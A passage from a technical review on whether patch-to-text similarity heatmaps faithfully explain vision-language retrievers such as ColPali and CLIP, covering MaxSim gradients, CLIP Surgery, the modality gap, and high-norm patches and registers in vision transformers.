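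Even if the effect is real, it may not be a defect of the map. People want a search for "rapid growth" to find a page about "fast growth". A retriever that does this must give "fast" a high similarity to "rapid", and a faithful map will show it.

### The theoretical arguments and MaxSim

The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that cosine similarity makes a poor saliency map, partly by citing a general critique of the measure by Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus. It doesn't measure the true influence of patches or prove that similarity fails to match it, although the poster by Zimmermann and Boussard states that they "prove" such a mismatch. Its three arguments are about vision transformers in general, and they are not equally strong when the model's output is a MaxSim score.

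**Embeddings mix context.** A patch's similarity may reflect content from elsewhere on the page. This is the strongest of the three arguments, and it applies fully to ColPali. Newer work on models that generate text supports it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) reports that such models can answer fluently while their image patch embeddings become only weakly tied to the regions they came from. ColPali also passes its patches through a language model, although its retrieval training may counteract this effect.

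Zimmermann and Boussard add that a patch with high similarity may still be unimportant for the decision, because the model's attention may give it little weight. That can't happen after ColPali has encoded the page, because no attention step follows the comparison. If the patch has the highest similarity for a query token, that similarity is added to the score in full.

**Similarity has no direct link to the output.** For Gemma-3 this is correct, since the model never uses these similarities to produce its text. For MaxSim it is wrong about the best match of each query token and right about every other patch. The derivative of the score makes this precise. If $S$ is the MaxSim score and $d_j$ the stored embedding of patch $j$, and no two patches tie for the maximum, then

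$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial d_j} = \sum_{i \,:\, j \text{ is the best match for } i} q_i$$

A patch that is no token's best match has a derivative of zero, so a very small change to its embedding leaves the score as it was, however bright the patch is. For the others, one common gradient method multiplies the derivative by the embedding itself:

$$d_j \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial d_j} = \sum_{i \,:\, j \text{ is the best match for } i} q_i \cdot d_j$$

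The right-hand side is the patch's share of the MaxSim score, so at this last step a gradient map is the same as a similarity map restricted to the winning patches. The two differ only when the gradient goes further back, through the encoder to the pixels. Zimmermann and Boussard partly concede this when they write that the map gives "a close representation of the late-interaction mechanism". Their objection applies much better to the losing patches.

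Attention and similarity are different measures, but the difference counts against similarity maps only if attention is the better guide to what matters. Researchers have disagreed about that since 2019. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* found that attention weights in text models often correlated poorly with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* replied that the whole model would not have learned those alternative weights, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation.

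Zimmermann and Boussard cite only Jain and Wallace, then a few lines later list "attention distributions" among the more faithful methods they recommend. For ColPali, a simpler reason to doubt that advice is that the model encodes each page before it receives a query, so its attention weights on the page are the same for every query. These weights can help explain how the page embeddings were formed, but not why the page matched "revenue" rather than "staffing".

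### What a miss is evidence of

If a retriever's map for a word peaks on blank paper while the word is elsewhere on the page, the benchmark records a failure. But if the map uses the same embeddings as the scorer, it correctly shows that MaxSim took its maximum from the blank patch. The miss is then evidence that the model localises badly, not that the map misrepresents the model.

Gemma-3, by contrast, doesn't use its similarity map to produce an answer, so it might read the word without difficulty even when the map highlights the wrong place. The tests don't require Gemma-3 to read the word or say where it is, so they can't show whether the model failed to read the word or the map failed to reflect what it read.

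Because the pages are artificial, one could easily generate the same page without the target word and compare the retriever's MaxSim scores for the two versions. If removing the word lowers the score sharply even though the map peaked elsewhere, the word mattered and the map failed to show it, perhaps because the word's content reached the score through another patch. If the score hardly changes, the model made little use of the word, and the map correctly did not highlight it.

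Two saliency maps can perform about equally well at localisation but differ in how well they identify the regions that influence a model's output. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) compares two kinds of map for an image classifier on 880 chest X-rays with boxes drawn around the abnormalities. One is Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, and the other measures how the output changes when groups of patches are removed. The brightest point fell inside the box about equally often for both, and the difference of 0.018 could easily be chance. But when the researchers deleted image regions in the order each map ranked them, the average remaining output was 0.269 for the removal-based map and 0.332 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better.

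This weakens the paper's practical advice to prefer gradient-based, attention-based or other attribution methods. Zimmermann and Boussard ran none of them on the benchmark, although all four measures work for any map with one value per patch. The abstract's "dissection technique" displays successive processing stages, from the original image to the similarity map, and the paper doesn't test it as an explanation either.

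Results from a neighbouring field suggest that the specific method matters more than the family it belongs to. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that generates text, by removing the 30% of pixels that each method rated most important in 1,000 photographs. It then measured how well the model's original output survived, on a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the intact one. The score was 78 for Grad-CAM, 74 for raw attention, 53 for AttnLRP, which traces relevance back through the layers, and 50 for the paper's own method. Grad-CAM and raw attention evidently missed much of what the model relied on. The comparison doesn't include cosine-similarity maps, so it can't show whether any of these methods would improve on them.

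Gong and colleagues cite the benchmark in passing but don't run it, and no replication or later use has surfaced. By June 2026, the list of models from Faysse and colleagues included ColPali v1.3 and several successors to ColQwen2, all newer than the models tested. ColPali v1.3 differs from v1.2 mainly in its training settings, so it may well still have the O-shaped region. The newer ColQwen models use different base models, and it isn't known whether they share ColQwen2's gradient.

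## CLIP: heatmaps that highlight the background

CLIP heatmaps have a weaker basis than ColPali heatmaps because CLIP computes its score without comparing any patch with any word. On ordinary photographs, CLIP heatmaps are often brighter on the background than on the object named in the query.

### What CLIP's training compares

CLIP learns from batches of $N$ images with their captions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write one half of its loss as

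$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th image and $y_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The other half swaps the roles of images and captions. The loss falls as each image becomes more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learns and which ended up at 1/100, makes small differences count. A caption that is 0.03 more similar to the image than another gets about 20 times the weight.

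CLIP's training loss has no term that matches individual patches to words. Radford and colleagues chose to match each text "as a whole" to an image, which looked easier than predicting the text's exact words.

To draw a heatmap, the software takes the vectors that the encoder outputs for the patches, passes them through the final matrix that training fitted to the class token, and computes their cosine similarity with the text vector. In CLIP's vision transformers, these patch vectors are leftovers. The class token last collects information from the patches in the final layer's attention step, which uses the patch vectors from the layer before. Nothing in the model uses the patches' final vectors. If $S$ is CLIP's score and $p_j$ the final vector of patch $j$, then

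$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial p_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every patch } j$$

CLIP's loss doesn't depend on the final patch vectors, though training still shapes them indirectly because they pass through the same weights as the class token. In ColPali, the only patch vectors that don't affect the loss are those that are no token's best match.

### Why words and patches sometimes line up

Some CLIP heatmaps do look right. Xiao (2025), in *Text-Image Global Contrastive Alignment and Token-Patch Local Alignment*, discusses maps that an engineer at the search company Jina AI made with its model jina-clip-v2. Words such as "moon" and "branches" highlighted the correct parts of the photographs. Xiao calls this an unintended side effect of training and offers two reasons for it. First, if the word "dog" co-occurs with dog-like patches across thousands of images, their embeddings may drift together. Second,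 self-attention can give distinctive patches, such as a dog's face, a consistent signature because that helps the model summarise the scene accurately.

Both reasons are plausible, but neither clearly favours an object over its surroundings. Photographs of boats nearly always contain water, so water patches appear alongside the word "boat" almost as often as boat patches do.

Xiao also gives a derivation. Suppose the text vector $u$ is the average of $M$ token vectors and the image vector $v$ is the average of $K$ patch vectors. Then

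$$u \cdot v = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_m\cdot v_k$$

so the overall similarity is the average of all the token-to-patch similarities. Training would reinforce pairs that often occur together, though only weakly, because it spreads each update over all the pairs.

The algebra is right for dot products, but the assumption about images is wrong for Jina's own model. *Jina CLIP v2* (2024) lists averaging for the text and a class token for the image. *Revisiting Multimodal Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2023) is closer to correct in describing CLIP's image vector as a weighted sum of patch features. But the final attention step adds up transformed vectors from the previous layer, and more processing follows, so CLIP's score isn't a weighted sum of the heatmap values either.

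Even if an image's similarity to a text were the average of its patches' similarities, the heatmap could still highlight the background. Suppose an image has one dog patch and one grass patch, and the text is "dog". If the dog patch has a similarity of 0.8 and the grass patch 0.2, the average is 0.5. Swapping the two values changes neither the average nor the loss for this image. Only regularities across many images could favour giving the dog patch the higher value.

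ColPali, a late-interaction model, is trained with a loss that doesn't specify which patch should match which token, and some of its best matches fall on white background. Xiao ends by recommending such models, but goes too far in saying they ensure that each token is "meaningfully associated with relevant image regions".

### Brighter on the background

*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often CLIP's maps go wrong and proposed a fix called CLIP Surgery. The paper tested five versions of CLIP's image encoder: two convolutional networks (an older design that doesn't cut the image into patches at the start) and three vision transformers. The test images came from four collections in which people had outlined the objects.

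Their main measure is score contrast. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, then subtract the average value on the background from the average value on the named object. The result is a percentage between −100 and 100, and a negative number means the background is brighter. They also report IoU, which is the area where the map's bright region and the outlined object overlap, divided by the total area the two cover.

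For the original CLIP, the contrast was negative in all 20 combinations of encoder and collection, ranging from −9.9 to −27.9. The stretching can't explain the negative sign, since it changes only the size of the contrast in an image. Li and colleagues also noticed bright spots in places unrelated to the label.

Switching to a gradient method didn't reliably help. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's contrast was also negative on all four collections, and on the convolutional network ResNet-50 it was barely above zero. Two methods that trace relevance back through the attention layers did better on ViT-B/16, with contrasts between 4 and 11.

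### Attention between unlike regions

Li and colleagues attribute the inversion to self-attention. Three learned matrices turn each patch's vector into a query, a key and a value. The weight that one patch gives another's value depends on how well the first patch's query matches the second patch's key:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s\,QK^{\top})\,V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the patches' queries, keys and values, $s$ is a scaling factor, and softmax turns the scaled query-key products into attention weights. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, a patch on a dog may give most of its weight to patches of grass rather than to other dog patches, and CLIP's loss doesn't discourage this.

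The direct evidence comes from measuring how much of the last-layer attention from the brightest patch on the similarity map fell on the named object. In most images the share was small. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inversion makes it likely that the brightest patch lies in the background, and a background patch that attended only to similar patches would also miss the object. The experiments with the repair are more convincing.

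Li and colleagues also blame the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately within a transformer layer. They compared the class-token output of each attention and feed-forward step with the text vectors of the correct labels. The last feed-forward network's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 with those vectors, well below the similarity the complete model gives to wrong labels.

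### A map for no text at all

Li and colleagues use a simple control to support a different explanation for the bright spots. They gave CLIP an empty string, so the text encoder received only the start and end markers. The resulting map looked much like the map for a real label, including the bright spots. On PASCAL Context, one of the four collections, they confirmed the resemblance by adding up the differences between the maps.

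Any one label appears to activate only a few of CLIP's features. The rest are common to all labels and produce the same spots in the background whatever the text is. Patches with abnormally long embeddings also cause such spots.

These invented similarities show how the common pattern can dominate a map:

| Patch | "dog" | Empty string | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
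| Grass | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Corner of the sky | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The heatmap for "dog" peaks in the corner of the sky, but that patch is just as bright when the query contains no words. Only the dog's head changes noticeably in brightness when the word is added. Anyone who has drawn a CLIP heatmap can run this control by encoding one more text.

### How the repair works

CLIP Surgery changes the attention, the route through the network and the final similarities, all without further training. In the attention step, it uses the values in place of the queries and keys:

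$$\mathrm{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

Each patch now attends mostly to patches with similar values, so information usually stays within the same kind of region.

The altered attention runs in a second path that starts partway through the network and skips the feed-forward networks. The original path continues unchanged and supplies the input to each altered step. When Li and colleagues altered several layers without a second path, the contrast on PASCAL Context was −7.7. Adding the second path raised it to 32.3.

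The last step subtracts what the labels have in common. For patch $j$ and label $c$, out of $C$ labels, the repaired value is

$$r_{jc} = p_j\cdot t_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} w_k\,(p_j\cdot t_k)$$

where $p_j$ is now the patch vector from the second path and $t_c$ is the text vector of label $c$. The weight $w_k$ is larger for labels that CLIP scores highly for the whole image. A side effect is that the map for "dog" depends on which other labels are on the list. For a single query with no other labels, the method subtracts the empty-string map instead, as in the table above.

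These are the results for ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context:

| Version | Score contrast | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.7 | 15.8 |
| New attention and second path | 31.2 | 43.5 |
| The same, with subtraction | 34.3 | 46.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the altered network, and the subtraction adds little. On average across the five encoders, the full repair raised IoU by 22 to 36 points, depending on the collection, and score contrast by 48 to 65 points.

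### The earlier explanation: pooling

Four of the five researchers had previously blamed pooling, the step that condenses the patches into one image vector. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) first tried an image encoder initialized with weights from DINO, a model trained on images alone. Its attention followed objects much better than CLIP's did, but the similarity map was still inverted.

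They then froze CLIP's encoders and trained only a new pair of final matrices on three million image–caption pairs, using three kinds of pooling:

| Pooling | Score contrast | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (a weighted average, as in CLIP) | −13.9 | 17.9 |
| Plain average | −4.1 | 19.1 |
| Maximum | 16.7 | 35.5 |

For each position in the vector, maximum pooling takes the highest value across all patches. It was the only kind of pooling that made objects brighter than backgrounds. ECLIP builds on it and also uses DINO's attention as guidance during training.

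The encoders stayed frozen and only the final matrices were new, so this experiment also shows that CLIP's patch vectors already contain the information needed to locate objects. Maximum pooling, like MaxSim, requires individual patches to supply the match, so the result supports the view that ColPali's training gives its maps a better basis.

The two papers may describe different stages of one process, which could explain why they seem to disagree: better attention didn't help in 2022, but altered attention did in 2023. Training with average-like pooling doesn't reward the model for keeping evidence where the object is, and attention can then move it elsewhere.

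Neither account fully explains why the maps are inverted rather than just noisy. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) contrasts CLIP with vision transformers trained to assign images to fixed classes, whose maps tend to favour the object. Those models don't normally learn from labelled patches either, so the lack of a patch-level loss explains why inversion is possible but not why CLIP's maps are usually inverted.

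The 2022 paper also reports results for reversed maps, in which bright patches became dark and dark ones bright. On ViT-B/16 and the PASCAL VOC photographs, reversing the map raised IoU from 17.5 to 36.3, compared with 29.3 for one of the attention-tracing methods.

### What the repaired map explains

Reversing the colours makes a map look more plausible without adding any information about the model. CLIP Surgery does much more than reverse the colours, but its maps have a similar problem because they come from an altered network rather than the one that produced the score.

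Li and colleagues respond that they aim to explain the original CLIP, and that methods which add layers, models or training don't do this. They say CLIP Surgery does, because it copies all of CLIP's parameters and trains nothing. Their own ECLIP fails this standard because it adds trained matrices. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) objects to both methods, arguing that changing the architecture also makes an explanation less interpretable.

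The objection is sound because a network's output depends on both its parameters and the operations that use them. CLIP was never trained with value vectors as queries and keys, and the second path omits feed-forward steps that contribute to the actual score. If one of those steps lowers an image's score, a map drawn without it can't show that effect.

Li and colleagues compare the maps only with outlines drawn by people, so the reported gains measure plausibility, not faithfulness to what CLIP relied on. If CLIP relied on the sea when it returned a beach photograph for the query "surfboard", a repaired map that highlights the board would still match a person's outline of the board better than an original map that highlights the sea. Finding out what CLIP relied on requires testing the unaltered model, for example with the attribution method in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders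 with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025).

The repaired maps are still useful. CLIP Surgery scored 29.3 on PASCAL Context at dividing images into labelled regions, against 22.4 for the other method that needed no training. A user who only wants to find the surfboard has good reason to prefer the repaired map.

### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of their shared space, a separation that Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. They encoded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found that the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart. All the vectors have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart.

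One explanation for the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings starts with initialisation. A randomly initialised network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, so two encoders with different random weights start out in different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the separation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations, including mismatched pairs, insufficient training and captions that leave out much of what the image shows. It adds that closing the gap after training may make a model perform worse. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), CLIP-style models still often have a pronounced gap.

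The gap is a tempting explanation for bad heatmaps, but it can't explain the inversion by itself. Suppose every patch vector is the sum of a common offset $g$ and an individual part $r_j$. For a text vector $t$,

$$t\cdot p_j = t\cdot g + t\cdot r_j$$

The first term is the same for every patch, so it shifts the whole map up or down without changing which patches are brightest. For cosine similarity this is only approximately true, because scaling the vectors to length 1 can make the first term differ between patches. Also, Liang and colleagues measured vectors of whole images, not patches.

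The narrow cone of text vectors is more relevant, since it offers a simple account of the empty-string result. Write each text vector as $t = \mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is the average of all text vectors and $\delta$ is what distinguishes this text. Then

$$p_j\cdot t = p_j\cdot \mu + p_j\cdot\delta$$

The first term depends on the patch but not on the text, so it adds the same pattern to every map. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between embeddings from CLIP's text encoder, so about half of a typical vector's squared length comes from the component the texts share. This would explain why a map for "dog" resembles a map for an empty prompt, and why subtracting the average over many labels removes spots.

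Such a gap should matter less for ColPali. Its tokens and patches pass through the same language model and final matrix, so the explanation based on two separately initialised encoders doesn't directly apply.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

A more general objection concerns cosine similarity itself. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study recommender systems that learn one vector per user and one per item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. If $A$ holds the user vectors and $B$ the item vectors, then for any invertible diagonal matrix $D$

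$$(AD)(D^{-1}B^{\top}) = AB^{\top}$$

Stretching a coordinate of the items and shrinking the same coordinate of the users leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the cosine similarities.

For example, suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 1). The user's dot products with the items are 4 and 2, and the items' cosine similarity is 0. Doubling the items' first coordinate and halving the user's changes the items to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the user to (1.5, 1). The dot products are still 4 and 2, but the items' cosine similarity is now 0.6. If the training objective depends only on the dot products, it doesn't favor either cosine similarity.

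Steck and colleagues prove this for linear models trained with one common form of regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting). With another form, the cosine similarities are unique. The researchers expect deep networks to have similar problems but don't prove it. One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine similarity from the start.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) uses that remedy to answer the criticism. If training scales the vectors to length 1, rescaling a coordinate generally breaks that constraint, so the coordinates can no longer be stretched arbitrarily. Bouhsine names CLIP as a model trained this way. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't remove the arbitrary stretching already in them.

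So the argument doesn't apply to CLIP's own score or to ColPali's token and patch embeddings, because both models compare scaled vectors during training. Zimmermann and Boussard cite Steck and colleagues against similarity maps in general, but that citation is weak evidence against maps from the two retrievers they tested.

CLIP's patch vectors are less protected, because training never compared them with text and the software scales them to length 1 only when it draws the map. The proof doesn't apply exactly, because the patches share their final matrix with the class token, so rescaling one would rescale the other. But the practical warning still applies, since CLIP's training did not directly control the cosine similarity between a patch and a text.

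### Newer encoders

*The Explainability Illusion* finds the inversion in two CLIP models and in MetaCLIP, which is trained in a similar way on different data. SigLIP replaces CLIP's loss with one computed separately for each image–text pair. Its published encoders have no class token, so the researchers trained a version that has one and found the inversion there too. They argue that there is no apparent reason why patch vectors in such models should be interpretable at all, although all the repairs assume that they should be.

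*CLIP Tricks You* (2026) used SigLIP to rank an image's 729 patches from most to least similar to a text describing one region. The patches in that region clustered near the bottom of the list. MetaCLIP showed the same reversal.

The evidence for SigLIP 2 is less direct. Its designers refined the training partly to improve localisation, and *One Patch to Caption Them All* (2025) gets text-aligned patches from it by applying the pooling step to each patch separately. Comparing the final patch vectors directly with the text would skip that step.

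In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless find that SigLIP 2 aligns patches with text rather weakly. They gave each patch the label whose text vector was most similar to the patch's own vector, then compared the result with human-drawn outlines. On PASCAL VOC, SigLIP 2 reached an average IoU of 26.8 and their own model reached 44.4. This test can't show whether ordinary SigLIP 2 heatmaps are inverted, because it doesn't measure whether the background is brighter than the object and it represents patches by the last layer's value vectors. No direct measurement of inversion in SigLIP 2 has been found.

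A bigger or better retriever doesn't necessarily produce better heatmaps. In the earlier TIPS family, the largest model scored 10.8 on PASCAL Context, while a smaller model trained to imitate it scored 30.4. The largest model did better than the smaller one on the other reported tasks.

Changing the training helps more. Cao and colleagues retrained CLIP with an additional loss, which trains the model to match the patch vectors that a slowly updated copy computes from the full image, while most of the patches are hidden from the model itself. Earlier versions of this loss covered only the hidden patches, but theirs also covers the visible ones. The PASCAL Context score rose from 4.3 to 22.9, and the share of photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption first rose from 52.2% to 58.1%. Since the new loss compares patches only with other patches, it seems that patches can become easier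 to match with words without being trained to match them, provided that training makes each patch keep its local content.

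## Background patches with abnormally large vectors

In many vision transformers, a few patches, usually on plain background, have vectors about ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm patches are one source of the stray bright spots on CLIP's heatmaps, and the pattern that all texts share is another. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes the high-norm patches and proposes a remedy.

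### How a blank patch comes to store something else

Darcet and colleagues worked mainly with the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Most of its patch vectors had lengths between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, and more often near the border of a photograph than in the centre, where people tend to place the subject. *SinkPruner* (2026) shows the same pattern in the image encoder of a multimodal language model, where patches with long vectors occur in repetitive regions and also attract spikes of attention.

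Darcet and colleagues studied what the long vectors contain by training probes, which are simple linear models that predict one kind of information from a single vector.

| What the probe predicted | Ordinary patches | High-norm patches |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the photograph (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
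| Category of the photograph, out of 1,000 (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 |

The high-norm patches contained less information about their own position and pixels, but more about the photograph as a whole. The gain in whole-image information was very large for aircraft and small for the 1,000 general categories. Darcet and colleagues propose that a large, well-trained model learns to recognise patches with redundant content, discards that content and uses the space to store information about the whole image. If so, a heatmap square over empty sky may be bright because of the aircraft in the middle of the picture.

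### Registers

The remedy is to add registers, which are extra learned tokens where the model can store this information instead. They pass through the layers alongside the patches and are discarded at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. Darcet and colleagues normally used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

Training with registers removed the long vectors from the patches of DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III (which learns from labelled photographs). The information in those patches seems to have moved to the registers. In one comparison, a probe identified the aircraft 73.3% of the time from a patch with a long vector, and 71.1% of the time from the register of a model trained with one.

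Registers don't always make objects easier to locate. Darcet and colleagues ran an algorithm that uses patch features to find the main object in a photograph. On PASCAL VOC 2007, registers raised its success rate with DINOv2 from 35.3% to 55.4%, but with OpenCLIP the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, the algorithm used the value vectors from the attention step, where the artefacts didn't appear even without registers. This may partly explain why CLIP Surgery, which computes attention from the values alone, produces cleaner maps.

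A cleaner map can also be less faithful. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), Lappe and Giese studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They let the class token, which becomes the image vector, draw on only the patches or only the registers in the last attention step, and compared the result with the normal output. The patches alone nearly reproduced the normal output in the two smaller models, but in the largest model the registers came closer than the patches.

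Lappe and Giese give an example in which the largest model's attention map looks clean, but the information collected from the patches has a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output of the attention step. The two vectors are nearly at right angles, so the map shows where the model collected information that had little to do with the result. They note that the mismatch is not this extreme in every image. They also found that the largest model without registers relied mainly on what its class token had gathered in earlier layers, so a model can bypass its final patches even without registers.

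A late-interaction retriever does not use a summary vector in its score, so this particular bypass cannot occur if the software discards the registers before scoring. If the index stored the registers, they would be extra embeddings that do not correspond to any location on the page.

### Why scaling to length 1 is not enough

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but this doesn't solve the problem because the vector's direction still determines which words a patch matches. In this invented example, the embedding of the query token "revenue" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

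| Patch | Vector | Length | Dot product with "revenue" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed word "revenue" | (4, 3) | 5 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary blank patch | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| High-norm blank patch A | (−14, 48) | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| High-norm blank patch B | (30, 40) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

Both high-norm patches score higher than the printed word by dot product. Scaling every vector to length 1 corrects this for patch A but not for patch B, which points in exactly the same direction as the query token. A vector of (3, 4), a tenth as long as patch B, would score just as high after scaling. If patch B stores a summary of a page about revenue, we would expect its direction to be close to that of "revenue", even though nothing is printed there.

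ColPali and *NeoMME* scale their embeddings to length 1, so a high-norm patch can't be recognised from the vectors the search engine compares. Finding one requires measuring vector lengths inside the model.

### Moving the long vectors

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, worked out how OpenCLIP produces these vectors and used the mechanism to move them. They tracked the longest patch vector through the network on 1,000 photographs and found that it became abnormally long after the feed-forward step of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons (single units inside such a step) were consistently very active on these patches and barely active elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons.

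Researchers can move a long vector by copying each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a chosen position and setting its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector then forms at the new position, without retraining the model or changing the image. They could also place several long vectors at once, even in the shape of a heart. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

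Moving the long vectors out of the image, into an extra token that the model had never seen in training, didn't change OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying photographs. Switching off the register neurons lowered that accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on the long vectors but not on where they are.

This undermines the idea that a high-norm patch marks a location in the image, because the spot on the attention map moves when the neurons' activity changes, even though the photograph stays the same. Jiang and colleagues showed this on maps of vector length and attention, not on patch-to-token similarity maps. But a similarity map uses the same patch grid, so if a patch's vector holds information from elsewhere, the patch's position doesn't show where that information came from.

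Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens to the content beneath the long vectors, using about 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them. The word made CLIP misclassify 50.5% of the photographs. When the researchers moved the long vectors onto the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6%), so the model had evidently lost the words at those positions. On a scanned page, this should do little harm as long as the long vectors stay on blank paper, but a word beneath one could become unsearchable.

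Hiding high-norm patches in the finished map wouldn't recover lost local information. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something comparable with an image generator that learns from an encoder's patch vectors. When they left the longest 0.1% of vectors out of the training loss, the generated images became slightly worse. Adding registers to the encoder after training improved the images. They conclude that the long vectors are a symptom of lost local information, and that ignoring these vectors can't restore it.

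### The dispute over their content

A high-norm patch would mislead in different ways depending on what it contains. If it holds a summary of the whole image, it could match many relevant queries, so a search might return the right page while the heatmap highlights the wrong place. If its vector is the same for every image, the heatmap would highlight it for the same words on every page, and it would add about the same amount to each page's score.

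Most of the evidence suggests that these patches hold a summary of the whole image. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification test on ImageNet photographs in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. In the largest DINOv2, probes were right 68.3% of the time with high-norm patches and 50.0% with ordinary ones. In the base-size OpenCLIP, the figures were 69.5% and 59.2%.

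In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They passed individual patches through its language model without letting the patches exchange information, and recorded which words came out. For 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, the high-norm patches yielded words for the main subject much more often than the other patches did.

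Wang, Zhang and Salzmann argued in 2024 that the long vectors don't depend on the image, because those from different images have an extremely high cosine similarity. Lappe and Giese found the same for registers, with the longest register in the largest DINOv2 having an average similarity of 0.9989 between images. This number is misleading because a few enormous coordinates dominate it. For example, if two images produced the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3), their cosine similarity would be 0.999. Without the first coordinate, the vectors would be (3, 0) and (0, 3), and their similarity would be 0.

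The model can use the small coordinates because a normalisation layer scales down the enormous ones before each attention step, and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values can give the enormous ones almost no weight. Darcet and colleagues' probes could also give them almost no weight, which explains how the probes found information about the image in vectors that look almost identical by cosine similarity. If a patch embedding kept such extreme coordinates until the final comparison, its similarity to every word in a heatmap would depend almost entirely on them.

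Varma, Rufail and colleagues (October 2026) disagree with the summary account in another way. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, they propose that high-norm patches are a "texture sink" for background, texture and structure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features, on registers and on high-norm patches. A vision-language model then captioned the image patches where each feature was most active. The captions for registers described objects and other high-level concepts, while those for high-norm patches mostly described backgrounds and textures.

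Varma and colleagues also switched off the five most active features and measured how similar the model's representations remained to the originals. Similarity fell by 48.17% for registers and only 0.31% for high-norm patches.

This is weak evidence against the earlier findings, mainly because Varma and colleagues used the small DINOv2, in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found abnormal vectors. Varma and colleagues defined "high-norm" as the longest 2.37% of vectors in layer 8, so they probably studied the upper end of the normal range. The captions are also a problem because they describe the pixels where a feature is active, so a vector on a blank wall could get the caption "blank wall" even if it stored the identity of an aircraft. However, a second check, in CLIP's embedding space, agreed with the captions.

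Switching off the registers' five least active features caused a drop of 47.05%, so the 48.17% drop doesn't show that the most active ones are especially important, either. Varma and colleagues attribute the effect to disrupting the registers as a whole, and acknowledge that their results cover only one layer of one small model.

### Which encoders have them

Baxevanakis and colleagues compared several families of encoder:

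| Encoder | Learns from | High-norm patches |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Images alone | No |
| DINOv2, small and base | Images alone | No |
| DINOv2, giant | Images alone | Yes |
| DeiT-III, even the small version | Labelled images | Yes |
| OpenCLIP, base, huge and giant | Images with texts | Yes |

Model size alone doesn't determine how common high-norm patches are. The base OpenCLIP has about as many as the much larger "huge" version, or more. Darcet and colleagues count the large DINOv2 among the affected models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in it that attracted a great deal of attention without having unusually long vectors. An attention map therefore can't reliably identify high-norm patches.

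Long vectors also carry different information in different designs. Baxevanakis and colleagues studied two encoders that progressively merge patches into coarser grids. In one, pixels could be reconstructed better from long vectors than from ordinary ones, and in the other, a long vector's position could be recovered from it perfectly. The reassessment does not settle the underlying cause.

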